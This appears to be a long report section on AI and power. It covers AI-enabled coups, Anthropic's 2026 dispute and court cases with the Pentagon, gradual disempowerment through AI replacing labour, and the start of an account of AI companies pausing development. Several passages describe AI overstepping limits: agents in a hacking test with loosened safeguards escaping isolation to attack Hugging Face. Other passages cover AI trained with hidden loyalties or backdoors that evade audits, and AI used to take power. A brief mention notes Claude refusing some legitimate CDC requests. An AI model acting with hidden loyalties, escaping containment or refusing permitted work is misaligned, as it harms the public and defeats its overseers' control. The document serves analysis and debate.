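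Armed force alone may not be enough to seize power. In March 1920 about 5,000 soldiers marched into Berlin to make a politician named Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The army's commanders wouldn't fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected government fled and Kapp's troops took the capital almost without a fight. A general strike then stopped the trains and cut off gas, water and electricity, and many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders. His troops couldn't run the power stations or ministries themselves. The central bank also refused to give him money, and within five days he gave up.

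A plot that needs many people is also hard to keep secret. Suppose each person involved has an independent 2% chance of refusing and alerting the authorities. With 200 people, the chance that nobody does is about 2%, while with five people it is about 90%. In practice, people's choices also influence one another. The political scientist Naunihal Singh has argued that officers mostly join whichever side they expect to win, so one early refusal can persuade many others, and a plotter who merely looks in control can win over people who dislike him.

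Rulers still need this help after they have taken power. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one, so rulers both need their soldiers and fear them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to AI, describes how AI changes this dilemma by giving the state more capacity but also making the ruler dependent on AI systems and the companies that provide them.

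Elected leaders who gradually expand their own powers now undermine democracies more often than classic coups do. A leader might appoint loyal judges and then prosecute unfriendly newspapers. Even then, the leader needs officials to draw up the charges and police to make the arrests.

### Three ways to do without them

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people across a broad range of work could remove the need for human cooperation in seizing power, even in established democracies. (Davidson discusses the paper on the AXRP podcast, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).) The paper describes three ways such AI could help a small group take power.

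One way to seize power with AI is to use systems that openly obey a single leader. Soldiers in a democracy can refuse illegal orders, and a few usually would. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI one job at a time and give a respectable reason for each step, such as lower costs or the need to keep up with a rival country. If the new systems simply follow orders from the top, nobody is left to refuse. This could happen without any deception, through a series of ordinary contracts whose drafters never considered what the AI should do with an illegal order.

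Another is AI that its builders have made secretly loyal to themselves, so that it behaves normally until they need it. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. The danger would grow if AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, because a system with a secret loyalty might pass it on to them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model seldom detected a loyalty that researchers had given it, while checks of the training data worked much better.

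The last is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A laboratory whose AI speeds up its own research may have internal models far better than anything it sells. A few executives or officials could then have the equivalent of thousands of brilliant strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while parliament, the courts and the press had only weaker models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on companies' internal use of AI, also describes how a company could gain such power unintentionally. A government might rely so heavily on a company's AI for advice and critical operations that the company ended up making the decisions.

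An outsider could also seize an automated army by hacking it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that this would make cyberattacks unusually attractive, because the attacker would gain control of the weapons as well as taking them from their owner. In the paper's most extreme outcome, one country, one company or even one person ends up with nearly all the world's power.

### Safeguards and who would have to adopt them

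Davidson and colleagues propose different safeguards for each danger, and both developers and governments would have to act.

| Danger | Main safeguards | Who must adopt them |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | Rules that government AI must follow the law and must not help with a coup; several independent suppliers for critical systems | Governments, and developers who build the rules into their models |
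| Hidden loyalties | Audits of models and how developers train them; protection against insiders and hackers | Developers, with outside auditors |
| Exclusive access | Sharing the strongest systems with several institutions; limits on what any one person can do with them; more outside oversight | Developers and governments |

These safeguards would restrain many of the people who would have to adopt them. A chief executive has to agree to let colleagues see what he or she asks the company's best model to do, and a president has to accept an army that may refuse an order. Such safeguards are easier to agree on before anyone knows who will be able to abuse the technology, since most people would rather give up a small chance of becoming dictator than live under someone else's dictatorship.

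Using several AI suppliers resembles governments' long-standing practice of dividing their armed forces, so that an army planning a coup has to reckon with a separate guard or police force. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cautions that this precaution works for AI only if no single coalition can block every way of regaining control. For example, suppose a government can fall back on any of three AI suppliers, but two of them run their models in one cloud company's data centres and the third uses another's. Plotters could block all three by winning over the two cloud companies. If all three suppliers used the same cloud company, plotters would need only that one.

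Safeguards can also concentrate power. A developer that trains its models to refuse illegitimate orders has to decide which orders are illegitimate, and its decision applies to every customer. A government agency that licenses AI laboratories can prevent a dangerous project, but it can also shut down laboratories run by the president's critics and leave a friendly company with a monopoly. Sharing strong models widely avoids this problem but gives more people the chance to misuse them. Davidson and colleagues would divide control among several institutions, which seems sensible, although the institutions could fight over it.

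### How likely an AI-enabled takeover is

A plotter's opponents would also have AI. Several companies now sell models of broadly similar ability, so a general who used one to plan a coup would face ministries, newspapers and rival companies using others. This is a good reason not to expect an AI-enabled coup soon. It is a weaker reason if one developer pulls far ahead or if the army is automated, because a capable model would not protect opponents such as newspapers from military drones.

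A coup also requires people who can occupy buildings and arrest members of parliament. A language model can't do either, and armies still consist mostly of people. The amount of military work that AI does without human help may therefore be a better warning sign than scores on AI benchmarks. But a plotter wouldn't have to automate a whole army. Kapp took Berlin with 5,000 soldiers while the other troops stood aside, and AI that could run the railways and the central bank would have solved his biggest problem.

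Courts could declare the takeover illegal, but they have no troops to enforce their rulings. They rely on officials to obey, which officials in established democracies nearly always do. If AI systems carry out a leader's orders, a ruling has no effect unless the systems, or the people who operate them, obey the court too. This is why Davidson and colleagues want government AI to follow the law as well as its users' instructions.

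A plotter would also have to trust the AI. He would have removed the people who might betray him, but he would depend on systems that he couldn't fully check and that might have their own aims or a hidden loyalty to whoever built them. This risk might deter a careful person, but a reckless one might try anyway and then lose control of systems that no institution could any longer restrain.

All this makes the probability very hard to estimate. Past coups happened mostly in Africa and Latin America, and none of the plotters had machines that could replace an army. Any estimate therefore comes from multiplying guesses. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that AI becomes capable enough, a 10% chance that a person in the right position then tries, and a 50% chance that the attempt succeeds gets 2.5%, while someone who puts those chances at 80%, 30% and 70% gets about 17%. It would be hard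 to show that either estimate is unreasonable. Even the lower one would justify a lot of effort at prevention, since a successful attempt might lead to the permanent dictatorship that Aschenbrenner fears.

### The assurances Anthropic wanted

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare,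 in which AI kills without a person making the decision.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have terrible consequences. Anthropic also believed that AI had made new kinds of surveillance possible, which existing law was not written to address. For example, a government may lawfully hold millions of scattered records about its citizens, which mattered less before AI, when nobody had time to read them all.

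A would-be dictator especially needs people's cooperation for surveillance and armed force. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on how democracies use AI.

The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in the matter. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that its competitors "would never hold any veto power over" his department. Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Waiting for a company to answer could be disastrous if the military had only minutes to respond to an attack.

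Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's position on more general grounds. AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

If the Pentagon really had no such plans, the dispute was about future uses. "All lawful uses" covers whatever the law may later permit, and the government's own lawyers often decide what that is, so a clause that is harmless under one president might become harmful under the next. A company's veto carries a similar risk, because a later chief executive might use it for worse reasons than Amodei's.

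### From an ultimatum to a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The California court later remarked that these threats fit together badly, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

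Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on them. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced that he was designating it a supply-chain risk and barring military contractors from doing any business with it. Some agencies blocked Claude that same day. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time, and Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the deal's safety terms were "safety theater".

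One of the two laws the Pentagon used defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress passed that law after worrying that a global technology industry left the military open to attack. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Lawfare, an American legal publication, could find only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers. It thought the government had some legitimate worries about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier but that the designation went beyond what the law allows.

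The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or "backdoors". He complained too that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth made the designation formal, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "we are very close here". In April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. These dealings make it hard to believe that the same officials seriously expected Anthropic to sabotage them.

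### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had invoked two laws, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. The table compares the cases.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on national security systems | Section 4713, from a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| What Anthropic challenged | That designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The separate designation under the 2018 act |
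| Ruling | August 27, for Anthropic on nearly every claim | September 25, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing a critic and had no evidence of a plan to sabotage | The Secretary had enough support for his judgement about the risk |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its views, and the Fifth by not letting it respond first. She also found that the company didn't meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had presented undisputed evidence that it can't change a model after delivering it, shut it down or read the military's prompts. The company has to train a new model to update Claude, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before use.

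The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but would not let it impose sweeping penalties on a company for criticising it.

The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with how the military obtains vital AI during a war. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude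 might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen Henderson, thought Hegseth had gone much too far.

In September, the majority, Katsas and Rao, held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a national security risk of the kind the 2018 act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They considered it Hegseth's job to weigh the risks of a new technology. At the hearing in May, Bloomberg reported, both had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic were enough to indicate a possible risk.

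The two rulings are legally compatible. Before the second one, the government had already argued that the designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The rulings' factual findings can also both be true, although they seem to conflict more. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't alter a deployed model, while the majority in Washington accepted that it was risky for the military to keep using Claude. Anthropic can't alter the Claude that the military already has, but it decides how to train later models, which the military will keep needing if it wants the best AI.

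Tests before deployment reduce that worry without removing it, since outside audits are poor at finding hidden loyalties. There is no evidence that Anthropic has ever built a hidden loyalty into Claude for its own benefit. The difficulty is that the same suspicion applies to every company that sells advanced AI. If an unpredictable model and a lack of trust are enough to make its developer a risk, the Pentagon could exclude any AI supplier it had fallen out with. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) complains that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what could count against them. (CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in the case.)

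On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

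### Who should be able to refuse

Anthropic's refusal had some of the effects of the refusals of 1920, making the government justify its conduct in public and giving judges a reason to examine it. But federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours, while the first final court ruling took six months. The refusal also didn't stop the Pentagon from getting advanced AI, because OpenAI was ready to supply it.

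That points to a problem with relying on several suppliers. Competition keeps any single company from extorting the army or ruining it with a hidden loyalty, but it also lets the government go to another supplier when one refuses an abusive request. If each supplier has an independent 50% chance of refusing, a lone supplier would refuse half the time, but four suppliers would all refuse only about 6% of the time. Punishing companies that refuse makes refusal rarer still. Other companies will have noticed that Anthropic told the appeals court the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

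Employees may be harder to replace than companies. Staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, although their employers compete with it. As long as AI companies depend on a few thousand skilled engineers, those engineers can refuse to build something, much as Berlin's power workers refused to work for Kapp. They will lose that influence if AI takes over AI research. (The next section looks at how the same thing could happen gradually to most workers.)

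The Pentagon's complaint also deserves an answer, because a company's refusal differs from a soldier's. A soldier decides whether to obey one order, usually knowing something about the circumstances, and a single refusal seldom matters unless many others join in. At an AI company, a few unelected executives can quickly set a rule that applies in advance to every copy of its model.

Anthropic's two limits were a fairly mild use of this power, because they were narrow and in writing, and the Pentagon could switch to another supplier. Amodei even offered to help it do so. Limits trained into a model are harder for a customer to see. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nobody at the agency seems to have suspected malice. But a company that wanted to steer a government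 could train its models to be unhelpful in certain ways, and officials might take much longer to notice. The safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose against a power-hungry president, such as published rules and outside audits, are therefore just as necessary for AI companies.

Congress could settle the immediate dispute by passing a law that bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. "All lawful uses" would then exclude both. This would be much more democratic than leaving Anthropic and the Pentagon to set the rule in a contract negotiation. It would help less in a self-coup, because a leader willing to break the constitution would also break a law on surveillance. In that case, the AI would have to refuse illegal orders, and someone the leader couldn't dismiss would need to have checked beforehand that it would do so.

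## Loss of political influence as AI replaces human labour

People could also lose power even if nobody staged a coup or misused AI, and every AI system did what its owner asked. Governments and companies listen to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI could fill those roles better and more cheaply, that need would shrink, and people's influence might shrink with it. Critics reply that votes and property would still protect people, or that the likely result is rule by a small elite, which would be bad but not new.

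### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that two things keep institutions serving people's interests. One is deliberate action, through voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is institutions' dependence on people, which is easy to overlook because it has always existed. An economy needs workers and customers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology needs living believers, so any of them will eventually fail if it treats people badly enough.

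Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas provide it mostly for their own gain, and customers can pay for it because they earn wages too. If AI did the work, people would no longer get their money mainly from wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. This could happen without any company wanting it, because a company that keeps slower and more expensive human staff loses business to one that doesn't. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon, which would make the replacement happen sooner.

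Workers might not notice for a long time that their share of income is shrinking, because their pay could still rise. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers get 60. If AI triples output while the workers' share falls to 25%, they get 75, but the share going to owners of capital and land rises from 40% to 75%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment is worse: AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. The paper includes a simplified projection in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not prove that workers were safe.

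The state depends on people to pay taxes, provide security and administer the law. Kulveit and colleagues think governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. They mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education, and democracy followed after two generations. AI could remove the possibility, described in the previous section, that soldiers refuse orders, and could help a government stop protests before they grew. If officials relied on AI to draft and interpret laws, those laws might become too complicated for citizens to follow or challenge.

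The argument about culture is less familiar. In the past, a community that adopted a ruinous idea tended to fail, and the idea disappeared with it. If AI systems can write, spread and consume culture, an idea could ruin its human followers and still survive. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts of their conversations with it became training data, and models from other companies now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. But people spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, so the example is weak evidence that culture could survive without people.

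*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the place where the loss of influence begins, because that is where people form the values that guide how they vote and what they regulate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people could lose influence before they lose their jobs. Teams of people and AI might do more work than people alone, and take business from them, even if the teams' human members had stopped checking whether the results reflected their own values.

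### How pressure in one area spreads to the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work for or against people. People could use one of these areas to fix a problem in another. For example, voters could insist that the government tax AI companies. But companies can also use their profits to shape laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, and the more of the economy they run, the more they can spend on opposing it.

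A remedy can also move the weakness to another institution. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a comfortable income. People who used to fund the government now depend on it, and it would lose no tax revenue if it later cut the payments or stopped paying its critics. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* compares such remedies to a shell game, because people who study one institution tend to expect another to solve the problem. Each remedy is reasonable on its own, but all of them assume that the other institution still needs people.

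This loss of influence could happen even if the economy booms throughout. It doesn't require a final shock or a collapse, unlike the accumulative catastrophe described in an earlier section.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by comparing AI to oil. A "rentier state" gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its citizens' work. Many such countries grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the "resource curse". One explanation is that the rulers of rentier states gain little from schools, courts or healthy workers. Drago and Laine expect AI that can replace labour to give every government and large company the same incentives.

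One answer to the common objection that people will always want human teachers is that parents may well want them, but a government that earns nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools.

A general strike shows how much a government's source of revenue matters. Suppose two governments each spend exactly what they collect and hold one month's revenue in reserve. The first gets 80% of its revenue from labour, through taxes on wages and on what workers buy, while the second gets 10%. If every worker goes on strike and all other revenue keeps coming in, the first government loses 80% of its revenue and the second loses 10%.

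| | 80% of revenue from labour | 10% of revenue from labour |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost during the strike | 80% | 10% |
| Time until the reserve runs out | about 5 weeks | 10 months |
| Cost of a one-month strike, as a share of a year's revenue | 6.7% | 0.8% |

If the strikers have savings for six weeks, the first government runs out of money before they do and has to bargain, while the second can wait until they go hungry. If their demand would cost 3% of a year's revenue, the first government saves money by granting it rather than sitting through a month's strike, while the second saves money by refusing.

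The example depends heavily on the other revenue continuing. In late 1978 the Iranian government relied largely on oil revenue, but oil workers went on strike, exports stopped, and the Shah fled in January 1979. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would be just as vulnerable to the people who ran the power stations and data centres, until machines could do those jobs too. The share of revenue that comes from labour is therefore a poor measure of workers' power while a few of them can still shut down the systems that produce the rest.

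### What oil states show

Drago and Laine say the intelligence curse will be taking hold when governments' revenues look more like those of resource-rich states. Oil provides about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and about 30% in Norway, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. But these figures only weakly support the warning. Norway and Congo depend on resources to about the same degree, yet Norway is one of the richest and best-governed countries in the world and Congo is one of the five poorest.

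Another pair of countries makes the same point. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money. (Oman's record also contradicts *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which names it among rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty.)

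The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think oil-rich rulers share their wealth when they fear a revolt, which benefits citizens who can threaten one. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would help against a government with AI surveillance and cheap drones, and they point out that a ruler who shares wealth out of fear can stop when the fear passes.

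Norway, whose oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen, did well for a different reason. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a working press when it found oil. This fits a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. The finding suggests that established democracies should be much safer from an intelligence curse than dictatorships, and that reforms will work best if they are in place before AI revenue arrives.

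There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on any of these comparisons. A reader commenting on *The intelligence curse*, an online version of the essays, objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions caused their different outcomes. Bad government may also cause dependence on resources rather than result from it, since a country whose government wrecks every other industry is left depending on its mines. Most importantly, Norway still needs its people, who pay most of its taxes, staff its hospitals and serve in its army, so its success doesn't show how a democracy would fare if it needed almost nobody's work.

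### Workers' share of income and jobs so far

American workers received 52.8% of business income in spring 2026, a record low (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Most of the fall came too early to blame on AI. The share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before ChatGPT (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The economist Gregory Daco says that even the recent gains in productivity predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026).

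The same figures cast doubt on the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at about 60% for over a century. The paper uses a different data source and defines labour's share differently, but workers' share is clearly less stable than the paper implies, and it can fall a long way without AI.

Profits have risen as labour's share has fallen. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, reports that American corporate profits grew by $400.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after growing by $74.4 billion in the first. These figures cover every industry, so they don't show how much of the increase went to companies that build or run AI.

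The evidence that AI harms employment is mostly about young people. In payroll research summarised in *No Widespread Displacement* (Smith, 2026), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread loss of jobs, but the employment gap for young workers in occupations exposed to AI had widened to 19%. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where AI can do or assist with most of the work. However, fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

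This looks a little like the first stage of the process Drago and Laine predicted in 2025, in which companies stop hiring juniors before they dismiss anyone. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The findings can all be true, because graduates who can't get software jobs may find work elsewhere.

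So far, AI may have made it harder to start certain careers, but it has not made workers dispensable. None of these studies measures political influence. They also provide little evidence about the AI this argument concerns, which could do nearly every job, because it doesn't exist yet.

### Votes and property without economic leverage

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most detailed criticism of the argument. He agrees that wages might disappear but points out that people would still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

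Davidson expects this to make a few people extremely powerful, which he considers a serious danger. But he can't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power too if their AI did what they wanted. He argues that these few dozen people could ask truthful AI advisers where their rivalry was heading, and would have strong reasons to agree on limits. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite obedient AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands over control and dies out as a result. Both numbers are guesses, and the wide disagreement suggests that the risk is very uncertain.

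Davidson argues convincingly against the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but he largely accepts that the billions of people outside those few dozen could lose their influence. He also concedes that elites wouldn't have to seek power for this to happen, only let the market run its course.

Ownership may not be a reliable substitute for work either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed comfortable for generations, so the example is better evidence of lost power than of poverty. Owners also depend on courts and police to protect their property. Someone who lives on shares and loses them has nothing to fall back on if nobody needs her labour, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn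 more. Most people also own few shares.

Voters have sometimes kept political influence without economic leverage. Pensioners do little paid work and cost governments a great deal, yet politicians in most democracies court them. This is evidence against the idea that governments serve only people who make them money. But pensioners live in countries where vote counting, tax collection, policing and defence are still mostly done by human workers with parents of their own, and a leader who ignored an election would need those workers' help.

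Formal authority can also outlast the power behind it. In Britain, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. Voters could end up in a similar position if elected politicians approved whatever their AI systems drafted. But British kings knew they were losing power. Parliament's army fought Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688, so this history is less useful for understanding a gradual decline that voters might not notice.

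The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. People form movements, pass laws and sometimes riot, often because of what they expect a technology to do to them. He thinks fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology itself does.

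Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that the upheavals of the industrial revolution led every advanced economy to build a welfare state, because governments feared socialist revolution. But governments made these concessions when factories and armies still needed workers. Carvalho worries that once AI and robots end this dependence, elites will have no incentive to support a basic income and some reason to undo older reforms such as public education. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, adds that automation could increase demands for radical redistribution while giving elites less reason to accept democracy.

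Davidson thinks society can deal with a gradual problem as it appears, with better information and powerful AI to help. That is sensible if people can still act on what they learn. But strikes and tax revolts work best while the harm is small and they look like an overreaction, and are least effective by the time the harm is obvious.

### Whether open-weight models would spread power

*AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that AI controlled by a few could undermine human rights much as oil wealth has, and that the solution is to make AI available to everyone. Open-weight models are free for anyone to download and run, so good ones keep AI companies from charging whatever they like. Citizens can also use them to understand a complicated law, contest a tax bill or start a business. The best open-weight models are only some months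 behind the leading models, so they already limit the companies' power.

Free AI models don't solve the problem of replaced labour. Carvalho points out that the market power of AI companies depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up, but that the loss of dependence between elites and workers does not. Free models could even speed up that loss, because every employer could afford to replace staff.

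People also need compute to run a model. A household that can afford to run one copy cannot compete with a company that runs a million. Compute is highly concentrated, and most of it is in the United States, as described in the section on racing China. Open models would probably move some income from AI developers to the owners of chips, data centres, electricity and land, who are also few. To give most people lasting leverage, a government would have to spread ownership of these assets as well.

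### Why one country can't easily opt out

A country could keep people employed and in charge, and accept slower growth. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work unless other countries did the same. Suppose its economy grows by 3% a year, while the economy of a rival that freely replaces workers with AI grows by 10%. If the two economies start at the same size, the rival's is nearly four times as large after 20 years and can pay for a much stronger army. The world's most powerful countries would then be the ones whose citizens had the least influence. Companies would also put pressure on the country's own rules, because the more profit a rule costs them, the more they gain by getting around it.

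Drago and Laine draw on *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), which argues that states must adopt whatever kind of society competes best, whether or not it is pleasant to live in. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and inequality fell. In the industrial age, having educated and fairly free citizens made a country stronger, but AI could end that advantage.

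Competition between countries may be less severe today than it was in the Bronze Age. A country with nuclear weapons doesn't need the largest economy to avoid conquest, as long as AI doesn't undermine deterrence. Rich democracies already give up some output for long holidays and early retirement, and they haven't been invaded as a result. Davidson adds that few countries lead in AI, so only those few would have to agree on limits. Smaller countries without nuclear weapons or AI companies of their own would have less choice.

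Those countries would also find it harder to tax the profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a foreign company that runs a country's AI, charges a licence fee and books the profit abroad. Ordinary corporate tax then raises almost nothing. A tax on robots is easy to collect but misses most of the profit, while a levy on AI revenue works much better. A country acting alone can therefore still raise money, although Drago and Laine warn that spending it on a basic income could leave the country behind others that spend theirs on more AI.

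*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should tax the text that AI systems process, and should start before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. As of 2026, one of those reasons is financial. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models the European Union, notes that governments there tax labour more heavily than capital, so a fall in labour's share of income by itself increases their deficits. Governments would lose this reason to want people in work if AI companies came to pay most of the taxes.

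## AI companies' attempts to slow down in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down more than once in 2026, even though they compete closely. Most of their pauses followed accidents and lasted a few weeks, and outsiders could check very little about them. Competition could make AI developers careless, because a company that slows down for safety may lose ground to rivals that don't. The pauses suggest that rivals can hold back briefly when they lose little by it, but neither company has yet had to decide whether to fall far behind for the sake of safety.

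### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first pauses followed an OpenAI test that went badly wrong. On July 8 the company set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI had loosened its usual safeguards to see how well its models could hack, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. By July 13 about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

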